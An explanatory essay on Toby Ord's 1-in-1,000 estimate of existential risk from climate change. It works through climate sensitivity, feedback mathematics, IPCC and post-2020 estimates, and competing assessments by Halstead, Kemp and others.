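# Climate sensitivity and tail risk in Toby Ord's The Precipice, and what the reasoning implies for AI risk

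## Ord's argument about extreme warming

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from each of the main threats to humanity over the next hundred years, from asteroids to artificial intelligence. Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000. One major reason he could not dismiss it was that the climate might respond to carbon dioxide far more strongly than the central estimates imply.

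His figure for nuclear war is also 1 in 1,000. For engineered pandemics it is 1 in 30, for unaligned artificial intelligence (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's) 1 in 10, and for all causes together 1 in 6. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord called these numbers subjective, order-of-magnitude estimates, and did not think his pages on each risk would compel a reader to reach the same figure. So 1 in 1,000 means roughly "nearer to this than to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000". The estimates also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. If people mostly kept ignoring the risks, he would put the total at 1 in 3.

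Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity can no longer avoid losing its potential, which may come long before the resulting deaths. This matters for climate change because the harm comes long after the emissions. If emissions this century made an unrecoverable collapse in 2300 inevitable, the catastrophe would count as happening this century.

Ord began his research expecting to show that climate change could hardly be an existential risk. He wanted to rule out a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and the Earth ends up like Venus. A paper in *Nature* reported that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this without a brighter sun. But scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse", which would bring about 40°C of warming. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this probably cannot happen either, though some models suggest that it might. The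 distant past was also less reassuring than he had hoped. The Earth has been much hotter than it is now, but at times when its land was joined in a single supercontinent, and the temperature record is too coarse to show whether any earlier warming was as fast as today's. None of this makes a catastrophe likely, but it took away the arguments that would have let Ord put the probability close to zero.

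### From emissions to warming

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord splits the problem into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause, and how much damage the warming will do.

In 2020, Ord did not expect emissions to keep growing exponentially, but he thought nobody could rule it out with 99% confidence. He imagined a new Cold War in which one superpower sees an advantage in emitting as much as possible. By 2024 he was more optimistic. Many of the direst climate predictions are based on RCP 8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate researchers drew up to represent possible futures. Ord now judged that the world was clearly not on that pathway and was heading somewhere between the lowest two.

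Equilibrium climate sensitivity, or climate sensitivity for short, is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level. A doubling would produce about 1.2°C of warming if nothing else changed, but warming also causes feedbacks, which are responses that add to the warming or reduce it. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change in ways that scientists find hard to predict. Together, feedbacks raise climate sensitivity well above 1.2°C and account for most of the uncertainty about it.

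When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a "likely" range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity. In IPCC reports, "likely" means at least 66% probability and "very likely" means at least 90%. The range had barely changed in forty years, although the definition of "likely" had, according to HeraldNet's *Carbon's impact on temperature worse than we thought*.

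Ord took the range to hold two thirds of the probability. That leaves a third outside it, and he put half of this third, or 1 in 6, above 4.5°C. The even split is his own assumption, because the word "likely" fixes only a minimum for the probability inside the range and is silent on how the rest divides. If three quarters of the remaining third lay on the high side, the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C would be 1 in 4. If only one quarter did, it would be 1 in 12. (The IPCC has since narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C.)

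To get from sensitivity to warming, one multiplies by the number of doublings:

warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ pre-industrial concentration)

The pre-industrial concentration was about 280 parts per million, so one doubling means 560 and two mean 1,120. In the 2020 interview, Ord supposes that humanity ends up between one and two doublings. Warming would then range from 1.5°C (one doubling with a sensitivity of 1.5°C) to 9°C (two doublings with a sensitivity of 4.5°C).

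Warming could exceed 9°C, because Ord gave a 1 in 6 chance to sensitivities above 4.5°C per doubling. At 6°C per doubling, two doublings would bring 12°C. Warming of 9°C or more is not very probable, though, because it requires both high emissions and a sensitive climate. If two doublings had a 1 in 10 chance, independent of the sensitivity, the chance of two doublings and a sensitivity above 4.5°C would be 1 in 60. The 9°C figure also describes eventual warming, much of which could arrive after 2100.

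Ord pointed out that when people say a policy will keep warming below 3°C, they usually mean the median outcome. If the climate is more sensitive than the median estimate, the same policy could lead to 5°C of warming.

Later estimates of the chance of extreme warming are much lower. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report accompanying William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, puts the most likely warming on current policy at about 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at around 5%. It puts the chance of 6°C, which once seemed to be above 10%, at well below 1%. Lower emissions account for part of the change, and better knowledge of climate sensitivity accounts for the rest.

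### Permafrost, clathrates and 13°C

Extra carbon may also come from natural stores. Ord concentrated on two that could have very large effects. One is permafrost, the frozen ground of the tundra, some of which lies under the sea. The other is methane clathrates, an ice-like substance on the ocean floor that contains methane. Each holds more carbon than humanity has emitted so far, and more than all living things contain. A complete release of either could cause more warming than all of humanity's fossil fuel use.

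Ord added that scientists either do not expect a complete release or expect it to happen gradually, over many centuries. But he could find no firm upper limit. Baum (2024) offers some reassurance about permafrost in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, citing a 2015 study by Schuur and colleagues that found that thawing was unlikely to cause rapid warming.

The carbon stored in permafrost and under the sea floor is a separate worry from high climate sensitivity. Sensitivity measures how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, whereas thawing permafrost would add to that amount. Even with moderate sensitivity, the world could become very hot if enough of this carbon escaped, so narrowing the estimated range of sensitivity does little to rule that out.

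Climate models are less reliable so far outside known conditions, so Ord estimated the warming from a clathrate release by borrowing a figure for a similar case, in which people burn all known fossil fuel reserves. That would release about 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon, roughly the amount in the clathrates, and would warm the planet by 9 to 13°C. Robert Wiblin, the podcast's host, included the figure in a list of facts he had copied from the book, which says that leading Earth-system models project this warming by 2300. The comparison with clathrates is loose because they would release their carbon as methane, which traps more heat than carbon dioxide but stays in the air for a much shorter time. They would also probably release it far more slowly than burning fossil fuels does.

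For the fossil fuel case, 13°C is high but within the range of mainstream projections. The notes to *The Climate Book*'s *How our Planet is Changing* give the IPCC's 2021 figures for its highest-emission scenario, which are a best estimate of 9.6°C by 2300 and a very likely range of 6.6 to 14.1°C. *What We Owe the Future* gives a lower estimate for burning all the fossil fuels, with 7°C most likely and a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. All of these figures assume enormous emissions, and by 2024 Ord thought the world was no longer heading for emissions that high.

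### Where the 1 in 1,000 comes from

The weakest step in Ord's argument is the last one, from extreme warming to existential catastrophe. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no effect of warming that could plausibly cause extinction or an irrevocable collapse. He thought substantial parts of the Earth would stay habitable even at 20°C. He was no more certain a year later in another podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021). He said it was hard to see how 6 or even 10°C of warming could destroy humanity, and that the most plausible route was a collapse of civilisation from which people never recovered.

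Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks that Ord's definition understates the danger. The book defines humanity's potential as the set of all possible futures that remain open. On a strict reading, an event that left even a minute chance of recovery would not have destroyed that potential, and doubt about how bad an event would be always counts in favour of safety. The objection has force against the argument from habitable land, since showing that some people could survive 20°C of warming does not show that they would survive and rebuild. It has less force against the 1 in 1,000 estimate, which Ord reached only because he refused to treat doubt as safety. He also accepted in the 2020 interview that halving humanity's potential would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe, and that this could change the analysis.

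Ord put the risk above one in a million even though no known mechanism leads to catastrophe. He said in 2020 that his estimate came "mainly" from the possibility that the models were not good enough. Humanity is changing the climate perhaps faster than it has ever changed before, and possibly to a level that the Earth has reached only a few times. Scientists could find every pathway they know of survivable and still have missed one that leads to catastrophe.

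Ord's precedent was nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Nuclear weapons appeared in 1945, and people soon worried that they might end the world, but nobody proposed this mechanism until 1982 and 1983. The idea came partly from research on other planets, including work on dust storms on Mars. Ord thought that scientists could easily have missed it, and that people who had feared the worst before 1982 were not foolish.

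The reasoning has a more general form in a paper that he had written twelve years earlier with two colleagues. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

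When the calculated risk is tiny, the risk from a possible flaw in the calculation can be much larger. "Probing the Improbable" uses the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as its test case. For climate change, suppose that the known mechanisms give a one-in-a-million risk of existential catastrophe, that there is a 5% chance that scientists have missed something important, and that the chance of catastrophe in that case is 2%. The possibility of a missed mechanism then adds a risk of 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. These inputs are invented, which is a problem for the method because there is hardly any evidence for the 2% figure and the added risk is proportional to it.

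Nuclear winter provides some evidence, but less than Ord's use of it suggests. The influential 1983 study used a one-dimensional model and found cooling of up to 35°C in the middle latitudes. Baum recounts that three-dimensional models later reduced this to around 10°C. Ord also leans towards thinking that the central nuclear winter scenario would not be an existential catastrophe, because people could survive in places such as New Zealand. So the episode shows that experts can overlook a major effect for nearly forty years, but not that the effects they overlook are big enough to end humanity's future.

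Few people were looking for such mechanisms before 1982, as Ord acknowledged, while thousands of researchers have studied climate change for decades. But most of them have studied moderate warming. Baum notes that the hottest scenarios have received less attention than even their low probability would justify.

In the 2024 talk, Ord explained the risk differently. After giving the 1 in 6 chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C, he said this was where "a lot of the existential risk was coming from". He did not mention unknown mechanisms in this explanation.

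The two accounts can both be true, because they concern different links in the chain. High sensitivity is a reason to expect extreme warming, and unknown mechanisms are a reason to fear what extreme warming would do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an existential catastrophe through some unforeseen mechanism is 1 in 250 if the sensitivity is above 4.5°C and 1 in 2,500 if it is lower. Then the total is

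(1/6 × 1/250) + (5/6 × 1/2,500) = 1/1,500 + 1/3,000 = 1/1,000

All of this risk comes from mechanisms that nobody has thought of, and two thirds of it comes from scenarios with a highly sensitive climate.

They differ on how new evidence should change the estimate. If the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C fell from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12, the total in this example would drop to about 7 in 10,000. But some of Ord's remarks in 2020 suggest that the danger might lie mainly in the speed of the change, or simply in its lack of precedent. If so, the chance of catastrophe would be much the same at any plausible sensitivity, and the total would stay near 1 in 1,000 however well scientists measured sensitivity. In 2024 Ord concluded, without giving a new figure, that the narrower range had lowered the existential risk, which follows only if the danger rises steeply with temperature.

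## The physics and measurement of climate sensitivity

A narrower range for climate sensitivity makes catastrophe less probable only if it shrinks the upper tail, the part of the probability distribution that covers unusually high values. That tail is long because of the way feedbacks compound. A doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming without them. Suppose that feedbacks supply a fraction f of the final warming, where f is the feedback factor. Then

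final warming = 1.2°C + f × final warming

which rearranges to

climate sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − f)

If f is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, the sensitivity is 2, 3 or 6°C respectively. So if the best estimate of f is 0.6 and it could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, the sensitivity could be 1°C lower than expected or 3°C higher. As f approaches 1, the warming given by the formula grows without limit.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this relationship to explain why decades of research had barely narrowed the range. The feedback factors of separate processes can be added together. In one group of climate models, water vapour and the related change in temperature with height contributed 0.31, clouds 0.22, and the loss of reflective snow and ice 0.09, for a total of 0.62. The models disagreed mostly about clouds. Even a modest disagreement matters because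 the effect of a small error in f on sensitivity grows with the square of the amplification. If feedbacks triple the warming, an error of 0.1 in f shifts the sensitivity by about 1.1°C.

Roe and Baker then assumed that the uncertainty in f follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. In their illustration it has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so f has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.40 and 0.90. The corresponding sensitivities run from 2°C to nearly 13°C, with a median of 3.4°C.

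Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable progress in understanding the climate would not narrow the range of sensitivity much. This is true of the probability of moderately high values, but not of the most extreme ones. If the feedback factor has a mean of 0.65, halving its standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C at 18%. But the chance of more than 8°C falls from 16% to 2%, which is a large improvement for existential risk.

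The formula explains why the distribution of sensitivity is lopsided, but whether its tail is fat depends heavily on the distribution assumed for f near 1. A sensitivity above 8°C requires f to exceed 0.85, and one above 24°C requires it to exceed 0.95. A bell curve gives some probability to all such values, and even to values above 1, which would mean a runaway that the Earth has not had. If the probability density of f stays above zero all the way to 1, the tail is fat, meaning that the chance of exceeding a given sensitivity falls only in proportion to 1 ÷ sensitivity. If f cannot exceed 0.85, sensitivity cannot exceed 8°C. Roe and Baker acknowledged that their extreme tail followed from the bell curve, but found that the range just above the IPCC's stayed hard to narrow even without that assumption.

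It also treats f as constant. Roe and Baker estimated that two known departures from this would lower f by only 0.01 or 0.02, far too little to remove the lopsidedness. Other changes could raise f, since some climate models become more sensitive as the simulated climate warms.

### Why the range stayed wide

The range of 1.5 to 4.5°C dates from a 1979 report by a committee under the meteorologist Jules Charney. According to Forster, Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out*, it came largely from the first two global climate models, which gave 2°C and 4°C. The committee attached no probability to the range. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 but returned it to 1.5°C in its fifth report, in 2013. By then, several estimates based on the warming observed since the nineteenth century had put sensitivity at around 2°C, well below the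 estimates from models and studies of individual feedbacks. The 2013 report also put the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C at up to 10%.

Researchers have since found that the observed warming constrains high values of climate sensitivity less than it seemed to. One reason is that aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution, cool the planet by an uncertain amount. If they have offset a lot of warming, the climate is more sensitive than the thermometer record suggests.

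The strength of climate feedbacks also depends on where warming happens, which climate scientists call the "pattern effect". So far, the western tropical Pacific has warmed more than the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean. Warming in the west helps the planet shed heat, whereas warming in the east thins the low clouds that reflect sunlight. Climate scientists expect the slower regions to catch up eventually, and feedbacks would then amplify warming more than they have so far.

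### Combining the evidence

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combines the physics of feedbacks, the historical temperature record and evidence from past climates. It uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior, a distribution of belief before seeing the evidence, and then weights each possible sensitivity by how well it fits each body of evidence. A value that fits the historical record well still gets a low probability if it fits the ice ages badly.

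The strongest evidence against a high climate sensitivity comes from the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when the planet was roughly 3 to 7°C colder. There was less carbon dioxide in the air, and ice sheets and dust reflected more sunlight. If sensitivity were above 4.5°C, these changes should have made the planet colder still, unless scientists have greatly overestimated the effect of the ice and dust. The physics of feedbacks is the next strongest evidence, because a sensitivity that high would require clouds to amplify warming more than satellites and detailed cloud models indicate. The historical record does little to rule out high values, but it is the best evidence against low ones.

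Sherwood and colleagues' main calculation gave a median of 3.1°C, a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. These figures are for the response over 150 years, which they expected to be slightly below the full equilibrium value. They then varied their assumptions by leaving out one body of evidence at a time or changing the prior. Across the variations they considered plausible, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C and the 90% range within 2.0 to 5.7°C.

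The upper tail depends most on the choice of prior. The main calculation starts by treating all strengths of each feedback as equally probable. A small change in f covers a wide range of high sensitivities, so each of those sensitivities gets a low starting probability. An alternative prior treats all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally probable. The chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C is 7% in the main calculation and up to 18% in the plausible alternatives, and this prior limits high values the least. Sherwood and colleagues thought it hard to justify because it assumes in advance that feedbacks tend to offset one another.

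Ord's 1 in 6 was therefore more than twice the main estimate, but close to the most cautious one. Sherwood and colleagues said their range was narrower than earlier ones almost entirely because the low end had risen, so their work is much better evidence that climate change will be serious than that it cannot be extreme.

They also considered whether everyone might have missed something. Giving many of the inputs fatter tails widened the 90% range only slightly, to 2.2–4.9°C. An unknown cloud feedback strong enough to matter should have left traces in the historical record or in past climates, unless a second, unrelated surprise cancelled its effects. This is a good reply to the worry about unknown feedbacks, but it doesn't address Ord's other worry, that warming could do harm in unknown ways.

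In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Splitting the remaining probability evenly, as Ord did with the older range, gives a 1 in 6 chance of a value above 4°C and a 1 in 20 chance of a value above 5°C.

### Estimates since 2021

In new reconstructions of past climates, the last ice age was colder and the Pliocene, a warm epoch about three million years ago, was hotter than in earlier work. At first, these reconstructions seemed to point to a higher climate sensitivity, nearly 5°C if taken at face value.

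Cooper, Armour and colleagues argued in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024) that the ice age is a misleading guide to climate sensitivity unless corrected for the pattern effect. Ice sheets on the northern continents chilled the North Pacific and North Atlantic especially strongly. More low cloud formed there, which reflected more sunlight and deepened the cooling. Carbon dioxide alone would not have produced this pattern, so the planet reacted more strongly to ice-age conditions than it would to a change in carbon dioxide. After making this correction and including the other evidence, they estimated a median sensitivity of 2.9°C.

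Two years later, Cooper, Armour and colleagues applied the same idea to the Pliocene in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (2026). They ran five atmospheric models with reconstructed Pliocene sea temperatures. In all five, the climate responded more strongly to Pliocene conditions than to a doubling of carbon dioxide, because smaller ice sheets and different vegetation and landforms had warmed the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic. Correcting for this lowered the sensitivity that best fitted the Pliocene evidence from 3.7 to 2.7°C. Combining both periods with the rest of the evidence gave a median sensitivity of 2.8°C.

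| Estimate | Median or best estimate | 66% or likely range | 90% or very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | none given | 1.5–4.5°C | none given |
| Sherwood and colleagues, main calculation | 3.1°C | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, all sensitivities equally probable beforehand | 3.5°C | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2024 | 2.9°C | 2.4–3.5°C | 2.1–4.1°C |
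| Cooper and colleagues, 2026, main calculation | 2.8°C | 2.4–3.4°C | 2.1–4.0°C |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2026, all sensitivities equally probable beforehand | 3.1°C | 2.6–3.8°C | 2.3–4.6°C |

Unlike the 2020 assessment, the 2026 paper cuts the upper tail substantially. The chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C is below 1 in 20 in its main calculation and only slightly above 1 in 20 with the cautious prior. The result relies on atmospheric models to translate sea temperatures into feedbacks, and on sparse evidence about the Pliocene Southern Ocean. It also describes a planet that keeps its ice sheets, and Cooper and colleagues warn that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could, over longer periods, set off feedbacks like those that amplified Pliocene warming.

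The climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues have argued for a much higher value. In a 2025 paper, they inferred a sensitivity of 4.5°C from the decline in how much sunlight the Earth reflects, according to *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026). In *Climate sensitivity*, the blogger Rovang traces the group's high figures to strong cloud feedback and strong aerosol cooling. Rovang also shows that, with the IPCC's central values for the other feedbacks, moving cloud feedback alone from the bottom to the top of its uncertainty range raises the sensitivity from 2.6 to 4.6°C.

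Known physics allows Hansen's figure, but it is hard to fit to all the evidence at once. Ice-age estimates that high omit the correction Cooper and colleagues made.

The record warmth of 2023 and 2024 gave the higher estimates some plausibility. Boardman and colleagues tested what those years implied for the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, has doubled. This is lower than equilibrium sensitivity because the deep ocean is still warming at that point. In 31 climate models, those that warmed faster after 1975 tended to have a higher transient response, so the observed warming helps show which models are more realistic. Using data up to 2024, they estimated a transient response of 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C, only slightly higher than estimates using data up to 2019. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical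 Pacific, had contributed to the record temperatures.

Other work from 2026 also changes the estimates only modestly. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, weighted 37 climate models by how well they matched observed temperatures. They found somewhat more warming per tonne of carbon dioxide than the IPCC had, with less uncertainty. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, inferred moderate sensitivity from observations of ice in clouds.

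### How quickly a high sensitivity would show itself

If climate sensitivity really is high, more years of temperature data may not be enough to show it. In *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025) assumed a true sensitivity and used a simple climate model to generate temperatures and ocean heat measurements from 2020 onwards, with emissions following a middle path. They then tried to recover the true sensitivity from those artificial data.

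When the true sensitivity was low, observations up to 2100 narrowed the 90% range to about 1.2°C. When it was about 5°C, the range was still 2.9°C wide after 80 years of data, and the central estimate was off by about 16%. The transient response was much easier to learn, whatever its true value.

The deep ocean takes centuries to warm, so most of the warming this century comes from the fast part of the climate's response, and much of the difference between a very high sensitivity and a moderate one appears later. The data also don't settle whether a given amount of warming comes from a stronger direct effect of carbon dioxide or from stronger feedbacks, since either could produce it.

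Bauer and colleagues considered only future measurements of temperature and ocean heat, so better evidence about clouds or past climates could help us learn the climate's sensitivity sooner. But their result still counts against waiting for more evidence before acting. Ord counts a catastrophe from the moment it becomes unavoidable, and by that standard emissions this century could commit the world to extreme warming before temperature measurements revealed it. Because the warming would arrive slowly, people would also have longer to adapt.

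### The chance of more than 6°C

Eventual warming depends on emissions as much as on sensitivity. In *Climate Shock* (2015), the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 6°C at about 10%. They assumed that greenhouse gases would reach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about 1.3 doublings of the preindustrial level. Exceeding 6°C would then take a sensitivity of just over 4.5°C, almost exactly the threshold in Ord's 1 in 6 figure. At the same concentration, Sherwood and colleagues' main calculation would put the chance of exceeding 6°C at about 7%, and Cooper and colleagues' 2026 estimate would put it below 5%.

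Lower concentrations reduce the chance further. At 600 parts per million, 6°C of warming would require a sensitivity of about 5.5°C. Fitting Roe and Baker's curve to the median and 95th percentile of Sherwood and colleagues' main calculation gives roughly a 2% chance of a sensitivity that high. The same method gives about 6% with their cautious prior and about 0.4% with Cooper and colleagues' main 2026 estimate. These figures are rough and depend on the far tail, where Sherwood and colleagues advise the least confidence.

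The later estimate of well below 1%, from the report accompanying *What We Owe the Future*, can't be compared directly with Wagner and Weitzman's 2015 figure. They counted warming that would take centuries to arrive, while projections for current policy usually stop at 2100. On a middle emissions path, Cooper and colleagues project 2.5°C of warming by the last two decades of this century, with a 90% range of 1.9 to 3.2°C.

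The emissions scenarios that climate researchers prepared in 2026 for the next generation of models also cut the highest path by about half. The previous highest path took carbon dioxide to about two doublings by 2100, the level behind Ord's figure of 9°C. The new scenarios make that level look much less plausible, though they have no probabilities attached. They cover only what people might emit, so they do not rule out a large release from permafrost or the sea floor.

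### Lowering a risk and learning that it was lower

In his 2024 talk, Ord distinguished between lowering a risk and learning that it was lower than people had thought. Replacing coal with solar power lowers the risk by reducing carbon dioxide emissions. But if climate sensitivity is 3°C now, it was also 3°C when Ord wrote the book, so better measurements of it change what people should believe about the danger without making the planet safer.

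In the invented example from earlier, if better evidence cut the probability of a sensitivity above 4.5°C from 1 in 6 to 1 in 20, that alone would lower the total risk from 10 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000.

Some of the good news about emissions is also a corrected estimate rather than a fall in risk. Policy and cheaper clean energy lowered the risk to the extent that they moved the world off the highest emissions path, but the world may never have been going to follow that path, and to that extent researchers have only corrected a mistake.

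Governments can plan to cut emissions further, but they can't count on new evidence to lower the estimated risk, because a scientist who confidently expected the next study to do so should already have lowered the estimate.

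## What extreme warming would do, and how economists weigh it

Ord's estimate depends on both how likely very high temperatures are and how they would affect people, and there is much less evidence about the effects.

### Heat and habitability

People cool down by sweating, which works poorly in humid air. Researchers therefore measure heat stress by the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that several hours at a wet-bulb temperature above 35°C would kill even a healthy person resting in the shade, because the body could no longer get rid of the heat it produces. They calculated that some places would start to pass this limit at about 7°C of global warming, and that the places where most people now live would pass it at 11 or 12°C.

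Cooler regions would stay below the limit, which fits Ord's view that substantial parts of the Earth would remain habitable even at 20°C. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, objects that habitable land does not ensure humanity's survival. Famine and war could kill people even in regions cool enough to live in.

Only a runaway greenhouse effect would make the whole planet uninhabitable. This would happen if the water-vapour feedback became so strong that the planet could not shed heat as fast as it absorbed sunlight. John Halstead, who wrote the climate report accompanying What We Owe the Future, cites models in which this takes at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than three doublings. He thinks people could not reach that level, because they could recover only 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels, while the projections of up to 13°C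 assume 5 trillion. The Earth has also been more than 17°C hotter than today several times without a runaway, although the sun was slightly dimmer then.

A moist greenhouse would be less extreme than this. The upper atmosphere would become wet enough for water to escape slowly into space, and the surface would settle at a temperature that few forms of life could survive. Kemp notes that some recent modelling of clouds supports the possibility, but these models are highly simplified, and one of them represents the Earth with no land.

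Another cloud effect could begin at lower concentrations. In one simple model, the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean break up once carbon dioxide passes about 1,200 parts per million, adding 8°C to the roughly 5°C of warming that has occurred by then. Halstead thinks that hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die in such a world. Kemp wrote that concentrations could approach this level by 2100, whereas Halstead struggled to think of a plausible way to get there. The lower emissions scenarios of 2026 support Halstead's view.

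### Rival estimates

Halstead built several models of the risk that climate change would directly cause human extinction, and struggled to get a risk above 1 in 100,000 over all future time. His best guess for the indirect existential risk, mainly from war between major powers, was also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get that above 1 in 1,000. Ord's figure is therefore roughly the highest that Halstead could reach. The philosopher David Thorstad also thinks Ord's figure is exaggerated, and used it as the first case study in a series of essays arguing that prominent estimates of existential risk are too high. Ord's admission that he knew of no plausible mechanism somewhat supports this criticism.

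The indirect estimate follows a chain in which warming damages farming, the damage leads to civil war, and the war draws in other states. Halstead finds it hard to see this causing a war between the United States and Russia or China. He thinks it could matter more between India and Pakistan, or India and China, but he expects other causes of conflict to matter more even there. He acknowledges that many of these steps have almost no research behind them, so his figure is also a judgement, though he shows more of his reasoning than Ord does.

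Kemp distrusts all such figures and calls Ord's "largely baseless". He thinks no single hazard is likely to kill everyone, and that extinction would probably take several disasters at once. He imagines a world that reaches 4°C of warming in 2075, where NATO sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight until a nuclear war ends the spraying. The people who survive the nuclear winter then face several degrees of warming within decades, along with a modified smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory, and they never recover the technology to cool the planet again.

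This is a story rather than an estimate, but climate change could contribute to a catastrophe this way without being enough to cause one on its own. Whether to classify such a case under climate change or nuclear war is partly a matter of convention.

Kemp also argues, as he and his colleagues did in their 2022 paper "Climate Endgame", that researchers have neglected the hottest scenarios. More than 60% of the IPCC authors *Nature* surveyed expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century, but fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports are about warming that high. This neglect makes very low estimates of the risk harder to defend, but it is not evidence that the risk is high.

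The IPCC now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it used to. It rates five "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather and abrupt, irreversible changes, by how much warming would make each a high risk. Between the 2014 and 2022 assessments these levels fell, in some cases by about 1°C. When a reader raised this in a discussion of the 2024 talk, Ord agreed that it looked like a serious change for the worse, and that "mixed" might be a better summary of the news about climate change. But the ratings are expert judgements that assume little or no adaptation, and they cover harms such as the loss of coral reefs, so a high rating does not imply a high risk of losing civilisation.

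### How much warming would cause a collapse?

One common way to estimate existential risk from climate change is to pick a level of warming assumed to be catastrophic, such as 6 or 10°C, and ask how likely the world is to reach it. But nobody knows what level would be catastrophic, and that uncertainty can matter more than uncertainty about the climate.

Suppose that warming would cause an unrecoverable collapse only above 6°C, and that there is a 1% chance of exceeding 6°C. Then the existential risk is 1%. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that 3°C would be enough, and a 50% chance that the world will get that hot. The risk becomes

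(0.98 × 1%) + (0.02 × 50%) = 0.98% + 1% = 1.98%

Allowing for a small doubt about the damage has almost doubled the estimated risk. Better measurements of climate sensitivity would remove only part of that risk. If they cut the chance of exceeding 6°C to 0.1% but left the chance of reaching 3°C unchanged, the total risk would still be about 1.1%.

A 50% chance of reaching 3°C may now be too high an estimate. Recent projections for a middle emissions path put 3°C near the top of the likely outcomes for this century. If the chance of reaching 3°C is 10% and the chance of exceeding 6°C is 0.1%, the total falls to 0.3%. Two thirds of that still comes from the possibility that 3°C is enough.

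The 2% is the hardest number to justify. Scientists can estimate climate sensitivity from physics and past climates, but they have no equations for how eight billion people would respond to warming, and no past case of warming that caused a global collapse. The environmental writer Mark Lynas has put the chance that civilisation would collapse at 3°C of warming at 30 to 40%. Even his lower figure gives an existential risk of 7.5%, thousands of times Halstead's estimate, if there is a 50% chance of reaching 3°C and a 50% chance that civilisation never recovers from a collapse.

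Halstead's case against such figures comes from economics. Some studies add up the effects of warming on farming, flooding, health, working conditions and energy, and estimate that 4°C would reduce the world's output by around 5%, compared with a world without climate change. Economists expect income per person to grow by several hundred per cent over the same period. If it would otherwise quadruple by 2100, a 5% loss would leave people 3.8 times as rich as they are today. Other studies, which infer the damage from the past relationship between temperature and output, find losses of about 25% at 4°C. Halstead trusts these less, but even a 25% loss would leave people three times as rich on average as they are today, given the same growth. He also expects that many people in poor countries may end up worse off than they are now.

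These figures make it hard to believe that 3°C of warming would destroy civilisation directly, by ruining harvests or making work impossible. They are much weaker evidence about indirect effects. As Halstead acknowledges, the models omit conflict, so they can't show that war is unlikely. They also omit tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic currents, which could weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa.

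Halstead's side can answer that wars and mass migration would have to begin with an economic shock, and that the models project only modest ones. But the shocks may look modest partly because the models leave out how one failure leads to another. Kemp gives the example of Caracol, a Maya city that got through one drought with few signs of breakdown but fell into a lasting crisis during a similar one, apparently because war and inequality had already weakened it.

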